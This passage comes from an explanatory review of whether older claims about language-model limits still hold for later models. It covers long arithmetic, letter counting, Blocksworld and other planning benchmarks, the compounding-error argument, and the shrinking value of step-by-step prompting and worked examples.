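| Qwen3.5-2B, 2026 | 3 × 3 | 26.5% | None | None | Bolton and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 E2B, 2026 | 3 × 4 | 0.8% | None | None | Bolton and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 2026 | 20 × 20 | 20 of 20 | High reasoning setting | None described | Mohsenvand |

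One version of the belief was true: models usually got long multiplications wrong when they had to answer immediately, without working or tools. This was true of GPT-3 in 2020 and the leading models of 2025, and is still true of small models. The limit has moved further for addition. Kreitner and colleagues found that even models with little or no reasoning added numbers of up to 15 digits almost perfectly.

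The broader claim that language models cannot do arithmetic was already doubtful in 2021, when scratchpads worked for addition, and by 2026 it was wrong for multiplication too. Deng's report on o1 may have been accurate, but the explanation that models typically can't go beyond the lengths they have practised did not predict how the next models would perform. Developers may simply have trained those models on longer numbers.

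Users of small models can still easily run into the old failure. A small model's wrong answers are easy to miss because they often look reasonable. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

### Sums with hundreds of digits

Even the best models still make mistakes when they add very long numbers without tools. In Mohsenvand's test, the three leading models answered every 100-digit sum correctly but began making mistakes on longer ones.

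| Model | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Each model had one attempt at each of 20 problems per length, so small differences between models mean little. Most of the errors by Gemini and DeepSeek came from reaching the 32,768-token limit, and a higher limit might have prevented some of them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the limit. Their wrong answers differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits but looked just like their right ones, so a user would have had no warning.

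Bie and colleagues had found errors at much shorter lengths in older models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models made a noticeable number of mistakes with 20-digit numbers, and more as the numbers grew towards 100 digits. They prompted the models for "just the answer", so their results are not directly comparable with those from Mohsenvand's test, in which newer models ran at high reasoning settings.

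Their study traces most of the models' errors to two kinds of mistake. Sometimes a model adds as if one number had been shifted sideways, out of line with the columns. At other times it carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These two mistakes account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The carrying mistakes roughly fit the formula that Dziri and colleagues used, with a separate small risk at each difficult column. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are difficult in this way, so a model has more chances to fail on longer sums.

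Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better at arithmetic when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. It still made a few errors when it didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

Perfect test scores would not settle whether a model can add numbers of any length. Mohsenvand proved that when each step can depend on all the earlier ones, as in ordinary written reasoning, no finite set of tests can rule out an error on a longer problem. Mohsenvand's system avoids this by showing a small model only three cells of a written calculation at a time, typically two digits and a carry. Ordinary software chooses which cells come next and writes down the model's output. Only 2,446 such views can occur, and Mohsenvand checked that the model handles every one correctly, so the error rate per step is zero and errors cannot accumulate. The system solved all 220 problems in the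 comparison, while the same small model solved at most 23 without the special training and software.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

GPT-3 was also poor at handling letters. Brown and colleagues gave it 10,000 scrambled words for each of five tasks and asked it to recover the originals. Given solved examples in the prompt, it could remove stray punctuation between letters in 67% of words, but it restored fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards. They pointed out that GPT-3's tokens are often most of a word long, so it has to know which letters a token contains before it can rearrange them.

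The best-known example of this failure is miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word, when it stands alone, into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the model receives three code numbers that don't show the letters. To answer immediately, it must have learned from other text that "raw" contains one r and "berry" two, and it must then add them. If it first writes "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter gets its own token, and the model can use the spelled-out word as a scratchpad and count the letters one at a time.

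OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 showed GPT-4o and o1 trying to decode a cipher in which each pair of letters stood for the single letter halfway between them in the alphabet. GPT-4o failed, but o1 worked through the pairs in writing and found the message, "There are three R's in strawberry". OpenAI chose the example, so it shows that written steps can help a model work with individual letters despite reading text as tokens, but not how reliably they do. The strawberry question is no longer much use as a test because it is so well known that a model can learn the answer "three" from its training data without counting. A fair retest would need a large set of words that aren't already well-known examples.

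## Planning and multi-step reasoning, retested on later models

Planning means choosing a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, when each action changes what is possible next. Until late 2024, many researchers thought language models could not plan. They thought models only matched patterns, so a model could reproduce a solution much like one in its training data but couldn't work out a new one over many steps. *Objective-Driven AI*, Yann LeCun's slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things that language models are not good for. LeCun was then the chief AI scientist at Meta.

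This belief is harder to test than the one about arithmetic, because testers can't tell from a correct answer how the model reached it. They therefore make the problems longer or reword them, and check whether the model still succeeds.

### Blocksworld before and after o1

Blocksworld is a planning problem about stacks of lettered blocks. The planner may move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a stack with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C straight away achieves half the goal but buries A under two blocks. The planner has to move C to the table first, then B onto C, then A onto B.

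PlanBench, a set of planning tests that researchers at Arizona State University developed in 2022, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. It also includes Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version that renames the actions and relations but leaves the logic unchanged. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared existing models with o1-preview, an early version of o1 that had been out for a week.

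| Problems | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 600 ordinary | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| 600 disguised | Under 5% | 52.8% |
| 600 disguised with new random strings | 0% | 37.3% |
| 110 longer, with solutions of 20 to 40 steps | Not reported | 23.6% |

The disguised problems had been the best evidence for pattern matching. Renaming the actions shouldn't affect a planner that works from the rules, but earlier models did much worse when the names changed. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate them back. o1-preview also did much worse on disguised problems, but it solved over a third of those that used random strings, which it could not have seen in training. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap in Logistics, a problem about delivering packages, with 94% solved on the ordinary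 version and 52% on the disguised one.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan* repeated the old claim but limited it to models without reasoning training, by putting o1 in a new class, the "large reasoning model". The claim was right about the models it covered, but anyone who remembered the title as a fact about chatbots in general was already out of date.

The researchers also objected to the cost of o1-preview, which was $42.12 per hundred problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved each problem in about a quarter of a second and guaranteed that its answers were correct. This is a good reason not to use o1 for Blocksworld, but it isn't evidence about whether o1 could plan.

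Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on much harder problems. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

| Planner | Ordinary problems solved, of 360 | Disguised problems solved, of 360 |
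|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so it is a strong planner to compare against. Gemini's lead is uneven across domains. It solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The models also used far more computing power than the planning programs, which ran on a single processor core with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

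Recognising disguised domains can't explain much of Gemini's score. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised a domain, including Blocksworld, from its structure, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training data. But in the four domains it never recognised, it still solved 134 problems with the disguise, compared with 141 without it.

The old result is still cited. In July 2026, *Search, Fail, Recover* described Blocksworld as a task on which standard models fail reliably beyond a few blocks, even with chain-of-thought prompting, citing papers from 2023 and 2024. This is defensible for models without reasoning training, since GPT-4.1 solved only 3 of the 45 new Blocksworld problems, but a reader could easily take it as a description of current models.

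### The compounding-error argument

In his slides, LeCun also gave a mathematical reason to expect failure on long tasks. He used the same formula that Dziri and colleagues used for multiplication, in which all n steps succeed with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, but counted every token a model writes as a step. With an error rate e of 0.01 and n = 1,000, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. LeCun concluded that language models of this kind "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. According to the trade publication PPC Land, he repeated the claim that they are doomed at a seminar in September 2025.

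As with multiplication, the result depends heavily on e. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to give the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e).

A model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 0.1%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the gain looks small on a benchmark. So even if the formula is right, it doesn't imply that progress on long tasks must stop.

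Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra and names three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

The assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful because some tokens are much easier than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens. If 50 of 1,000 tokens each have a 1% risk of error and the rest have none, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

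Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

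Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with its own, some of them deliberately wrong. The more wrong answers it put in, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. One mistake therefore made the next more likely, which is worse than the formula's assumption that errors are independent. Larger models had the same problem.

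Reasoning models were not affected by earlier mistakes in the conversation, and they could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Under LeCun's formula, a chain of 2,100 steps succeeds even half the time only if the error rate is at most about one in 3,000 per step.

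Recovery matters most of all. Miranda suggests modelling it as a chain with two states, on track and off track, and a certain chance of moving between them at each step. Suppose that a model goes off track at 1% of steps, as before, but when it is off track it finds and repairs the mistake with a probability of 10% per step. In the long run it is on track

0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 91%

of the time, however long the chain. Without recovery, the chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps was 0.004%.

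A model can recover in this way only while it can still revise its work, as it can during its reasoning or, if it is an agent, after a test fails. It can't correct a mistake in a finished answer, so the original formula still fairly describes tasks in which the model must write a long answer perfectly the first time.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models had only postponed the failures of earlier models. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on well-known puzzles that they could make steadily larger.

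The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 disks take 1,023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks. The models' accuracy began to fall sharply at 7 or 8 disks and soon reached almost zero.

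Two other findings seemed to point to a deeper problem. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of room for more. When the team put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, the model still failed at about the same size.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, argued that the experiment was at fault because a long list of moves could exceed a model's output limit. It quoted a model that stopped because the list was getting too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, so the limit can't explain a collapse at 8, as a corrected version of the reply concedes. Shojaee and colleagues answered that with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long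 before any limit.

Lawsen also asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. There were few trials, and the program is in many textbooks, so a model could have recalled it. Still, the result suggests that the models had learned the method but failed to carry it out. Sinha and colleagues interpret the Apple results the same way.

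Later tests support Apple on the output limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. It still struggled with about 8 disks or more. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested models on up to 8 disks, and no answer was cut off.

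The reply was right about another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple's team included cases with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for not solving them. The team later dropped those cases and pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

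When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. The largest versions are simpler than their size suggests, because the boat holds four. Two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat these two trips until everyone is across. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where no such routine works.

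So Apple's experiment found that the reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when carrying out long procedures, even ones they knew. The paper also suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". A test of one generation can't establish this, because performance would collapse in the same way if the models were simply making errors that the next generation will make less often.

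Engineers could also make long tasks more reliable without waiting for better models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. The system gives each move to separate model calls and chooses among their answers by vote. Voting lowers the error rate sharply if the calls err independently. When each of three calls is wrong 1% of the time, a majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 74%.

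### Sliding tiles

In a sliding-tile puzzle, numbered tiles fill all but one cell of a square board, and the player puts them in order by sliding them into the gap. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 random eight-tile puzzles to solve without running code. The hardest possible puzzle of this size needs 31 moves.

GPT-5-Thinking did best, but its first attempts solved 8% of the puzzles with a plain prompt and 30% with a prompt that demonstrated a search method. When the researchers let it continue from its last valid position, described its mistake and told it the length of the shortest solution, it solved 68%. Its solutions took 24 minutes on average and used more than twice the necessary moves.

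The researchers then removed the need to keep track of the board. They showed the model the current position, its previous move and a list of the valid moves, and asked it to pick one. No model solved any puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. The researchers took this as evidence of weak planning, and it is some evidence, since the model could at least have avoided undoing its previous move. But each request started afresh, so the model couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next, and a single repeated position ended the attempt. A model that can plan a whole solution in one go might still fail under these conditions.

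Less than a year later, results on the same kind of puzzle were very different. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested models on larger, four-by-four boards with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves. The models again had no tools and had to give all their moves in one answer.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Solved by a shortest route |
|---|---|---|
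| Astra | 100% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% |

Each model made 960 attempts. The three best also succeeded in all 240 attempts at puzzles that needed 50 or 60 moves, though Astra averaged 71 more moves than necessary and the others averaged even more.

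Cheng and Ling's retest isn't directly comparable to the original test, because they chose boards on which a solver never has to move a tile away from its goal, whereas random puzzles often require it. Claude Haiku 4.5's score suggests that this made the task easier. Haiku is a small model from October 2025, only two months newer than GPT-5, and is unlikely to be so much better at planning. Some of the rise from 30% to 100% is therefore due to the choice of puzzles, but nobody can tell how much without GPT-5-Thinking's score on the new boards.

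Still, the models in this test faced the same boards, and the weaker ones failed often. The best models of late 2026 can write out dozens of correct moves in a row while keeping track of a changing board, which the 2025 study found models could not do reliably. They are much worse at finding a short solution, even though the prompt asked for the shortest. Corrêa and colleagues note that planning programs also keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

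### Mathematical reasoning in late 2026

A mathematical proof is a hard test of multi-step reasoning, because a single false step can invalidate it. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November the company released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow between two corners of a many-dimensional solid. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, reported it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026). The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

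Both problems had been open for years, so the models can't have copied the answers. These results rule out the broad belief that systems built on language models can't reason over many steps, but they don't show that a model can write a long proof correctly at the first attempt. A system that produces many drafts and discards the bad ones can succeed even if most drafts contain errors, so the assumption that a system can't recover from errors fails here too.

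### Weaknesses that later models kept

The beliefs that lasted longest were mostly about which tasks are harder for models, not which are impossible. In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues started from the fact that models learn by predicting text. They therefore expected models to be more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

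One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. GPT-4 also did worse on rare tasks than on common ones. It translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual form of Pig Latin and 23% into a rare variant.

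McCoy and colleagues said they were not claiming that models couldn't do these tasks. They used simple prompts and accepted that better ones would raise the scores. Their comparison between likely and unlikely answers can still hold for a new generation, since a better model may improve on both and still do worse on the unlikely ones. The team found this pattern when they tested o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate, and wrote less reasoning, when the answer was likely.

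A similar weakness on disguised planning problems has shrunk in later models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems when they were disguised, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer.

Irrelevant wording can also mislead a model. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), another study from Apple, turned grade-school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further, by up to 65 percentage points, when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones. Reasoning training had therefore not removed the weakness by 2024. The planning retests don't show whether later models still have it,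 because their problems contain no misleading remarks.

Models also had trouble recognising that a problem has no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 Blocksworld problems to make them unsolvable. o1-preview correctly called 27 of them impossible, but for 54 it wrote out a full plan, which was bound to be wrong. This error is similar to GPT-3's tendency to answer nonsense questions. Earlier models almost never recognised an impossible problem, so o1-preview was an improvement. But on the problems disguised with random strings, it also called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

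GPT-5 still failed many hard logic puzzles. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on 21 kinds of puzzle at four levels of difficulty. On at least nine kinds, it solved all five puzzles at the lowest level and none of the five at the highest. On some, it also wrote less reasoning at the highest level than at the one below, as Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had found with older models. In Mosaic, for instance, its reasoning fell from about 22,000 tokens to 9,000. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do, but they do show that the tendency to give up early persisted in a newer model than those the Apple team tested.

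Long conversations can still lower accuracy too. When Sinha and colleagues replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, models without reasoning were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Leaving the models' own mistakes in the conversation lowered accuracy more. People using such a model for a long task therefore have good reason to delete failed attempts or start a new conversation. Failed attempts seem to matter much less with a reasoning model.

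## Experiments on step-by-step instructions and worked examples

The retests of arithmetic and planning changed only the model, while prompting experiments also vary the prompt. Researchers give several models the same questions, with and without a technique, and compare how much the technique raises each model's score. If it raises an older model's score but not a newer one's, the advice to use it is out of date for the newer model.

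Experiments on telling a model to think step by step have had mostly consistent results. The instruction produced very large gains in 2022, smaller gains on non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, and almost none on most reasoning models. Results for worked examples are more mixed, because an example can serve several purposes and only some of them have become unnecessary.

### The gains of 2022

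Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems in a prompt, each with its working written out. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples gave only the answers and 56.9% when they also showed the working.

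Kojima, Gu and colleagues then got much of the same effect without examples by starting the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022). They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on two sets of maths problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples without working | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
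| Eight examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Examples without working added only five points on GSM8K, so the working mattered far more than the examples did.

Adding the phrase to every prompt was an overgeneralisation even in 2022. The phrase made little difference on two sets of easy arithmetic problems, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports more broadly that step-by-step prompting helps substantially only with mathematical, logical or algorithmic problems.

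Kojima and colleagues' question-only prompt ended with words such as "The answer is", which pushed the model to answer at once. They therefore compared written reasoning with no written reasoning, rather than with what the model would have done without that push, and this matters for all the later experiments.

The wording at the end of the prompt also affected the scores. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the question-only prompt scored 12.7% with one ending and 54.3% with another. The step-by-step prompt scored 54.8% and 52.3% with the same two endings. Asking for step-by-step reasoning therefore raised the score by about 42 percentage points with the first ending and lowered it by two with the second.

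### Why the phrase stopped mattering

The usual explanation is that newer models write out their steps anyway. The step-by-step instruction only made a model produce working that it could build on, without giving it any information about the problem, so it adds nothing when the model already produces that working.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a problem about mixing two drinks, for which the answer is 15 litres of water. Mathstral, a small model that its developer tuned for mathematics, worked through the quantities in order and reached 15. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, began with "16 liters" and then did the calculation. It reached 15, but then reasoned its way back to 16. The researchers chose this problem to show the contrast, and Llama does sometimes work in order without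 a reminder.

Their scores on the whole GSM8K test fit the explanation. The plain prompt here was just the problem, with nothing to discourage working.

| Model | Plain prompt | With "Let's think step by step" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 points |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 points |

The title is about models improving, but all three date from 2024. The experiment therefore compares models with different training, not successive generations.

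Models pick up the habit in training. Developers include many step-by-step solutions in the data for instruction tuning, and reasoning models get a further push from reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this worked for an experimental model called R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave each one a reward, r, for a correct result and the right format. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

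A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. The correct ones have an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58, so training favours whatever the model did in the correct ones. Training did not reward length directly, but longer working led to correct answers more often, and the average response grew steadily longer during training. Accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

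Every training prompt also told R1-Zero to think through the problem before answering. In a sense the old instruction is still there, but DeepSeek gave it thousands of times during training so that users don't have to.

### Hard multiple-choice questions

If this explanation is right, the phrase should help most when compared with a prompt that forbids the model from writing out its reasoning, and should help very little with a model that reasons without being asked.

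In a 2025 Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. They asked every question 25 times with each of three prompts. One told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", another added "Think step by step", and the third did not specify how to answer.

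The step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy on the five non-reasoning models compared with the direct prompt, in which the models were told not to reason. The gains ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But when the researchers neither asked for reasoning nor forbade it, many of the models wrote some out. Much of the measured gain therefore came from lifting the ban, and a user who had never imposed one would have gained less.

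On reasoning models, the step-by-step instruction improved performance by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but reduced it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made responses take 20% to 80% longer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds. Few people would accept that delay for a 3% gain, though someone with a small number of important questions reasonably might.

Asking each question 25 times also revealed a drawback that a single trial would have hidden. With the phrase, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered more questions correctly on average, but the share it got right all 25 times fell by 17.2%. Slight inconsistency is enough to cause this. A model that answers a question correctly 98% of the time will get it right in all 25 trials only about 60% of the time (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). Longer working gives the model more chances to make a mistake on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

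Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, ran a much larger comparison of eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. They tested every technique on eight models that ran without built-in reasoning and four that ran with it. The table gives average accuracy for six of the techniques.

| Technique | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a letter only | 48.3% | 70.8% |
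| Think step by step | 52.7% | 70.7% |
| Make a plan, then solve | 52.9% | 70.3% |
| Write similar solved questions first | 53.0% | 70.5% |
| Write a background document first | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Repeat the prompt | 47.1% | 70.5% |

The techniques that prompt a model to reason raised scores by about four points in the group without reasoning and had no measurable effect in the other. Plans, similar problems and role descriptions did about as well as the plain phrase, as one would expect if they all work simply by getting the model to write something before it answers.

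The two groups contain different models, so comparing them does not show how switching on reasoning affects a given model. Preet and colleagues tested that separately, using only the direct prompt. Switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. GPT-5.4's gain was far larger than any gain from a prompt among the models in the first group.

Each model answered each question only once, and the study covers only multiple-choice questions. The scoring also affected the results. When a model uses the technique of writing similar solved questions, it produces several answers in the required format, one for each question it invents. Preet and colleagues counted the last answer. Counting the first would have changed that technique's score by more than 30 points.

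### Software tasks

Programming allows a stricter test because researchers can run the code. In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 11 published methods, most of them developed with GPT-3.5, on GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini. They averaged the results of three runs.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's score from 90.4% to 91.5%, or about two problems. o1-mini's score rose from 93.9% to 94.1%, which is less than one problem. OpenAI's restrictions kept the researchers from asking o1-mini for its chain of thought, so they gave it steps that GPT-4o had written. The o1-mini result therefore measures the effect of providing another model's steps rather than the effect of asking the model to think step by step.

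The methods that still helped both models ran the code. In AgentCoder, one copy of the model writes a program, another writes tests for it, and the system runs the tests and sends any failures back for correction. This took GPT-4o to 96.3% and o1-mini to 95.1%. Without the test results and the rounds of correction, the same method scored 87.8% and 89.6%, which is worse than a plain request. The test results, rather than the elaborate prompts, were evidently the useful part, because they gave the model information it couldn't have gotten by thinking longer.

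Step-by-step prompting produced better one-sentence descriptions of code, but only with GPT-4o. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of its descriptions of Python functions rose from 3.71 to 4.31, while o1-mini's fell from 4.12 to 4.09. A language model gave these ratings, so they may partly reflect its bias toward certain kinds of description. The prompt also asked GPT-4o five specific questions about each function, such as what it takes in and returns, which is much more guidance than "think step by step".

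### Worked examples

The evidence suggests that strong models now rarely need examples of how to solve a problem, at least in school mathematics, but that they can still badly need examples of the format.

Wang and colleagues found an extreme case when they had the models translate functions from Python to Java. With a plain request, GPT-4o scored zero and o1-mini 8.5%. The models often wrapped the function in a complete Java class, but the tests required the function alone. Adding a single example to the prompt raised the scores to 77.6% and 80.3%. The models could already translate the functions, and the example showed the required format, which o1-mini couldn't work out by reasoning.

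Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that a similar mismatch had distorted earlier results in mathematics. Widely used scoring software took the last number in a reply as the answer. Models given no examples often put their answer in a marked box and then kept writing, so the software sometimes picked up the wrong number. Examples helped partly because they taught models to end with the answer. Once the researchers corrected the scoring, strong models such as the larger Qwen2.5 ones did about as well without examples as with them, and often better.

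They then damaged the examples to see whether the models were using them. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" made almost no difference for Qwen2.5 72B, which is good evidence that the model was largely ignoring the reasoning in them. Examples still raised the scores of older models such as Llama 2 7B, and of the very small Llama 3.2 1B.

Worked examples can also lower accuracy. In tests by Pushkin and colleagues, Mathstral solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems with no examples, but at most 74.2% when given example solutions from GSM8K's training set. People had written those solutions in a style quite unlike Mathstral's, and the researchers suspected that imitating it distracted the model. To test this, they used Mathstral's own correct solutions as the examples instead, and accuracy recovered to 83.6%, about the same as with no examples.

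The paper's claim about Qwen2.5 7B is weaker. It reports that the model scored 83.4% with human-written examples, compared with 88.6% with a plain prompt. But its results also include a score of 87.6% with four examples, when the researchers asked the model for its final number in a follow-up question. The scoring method mattered even more with a single example. Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched for the expected answer marker, and 86.9% when the researchers used the follow-up question.

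Advice about reasoning models often also says to leave examples out. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) recommends against few-shot prompting for DeepSeek-R1, on the grounds that it has been shown to make the model worse at complex tasks. That may well be right for difficult problems with a clear answer, but it does not hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. Labelled reviews show the model where the line falls between positive and very positive in a particular set of labels, which it cannot work out by reasoning alone.

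### Three pairs of older and newer models

Rudyk and colleagues chose three pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model from the same developer, whereas most of these experiments compare whichever models the researchers had available. They gave all six models the same 195 programming tasks. The table shows the average number of tasks each model solved over three runs. The prompt in the last column combined the instruction to explain each step with two good examples and two deliberately wrong ones.

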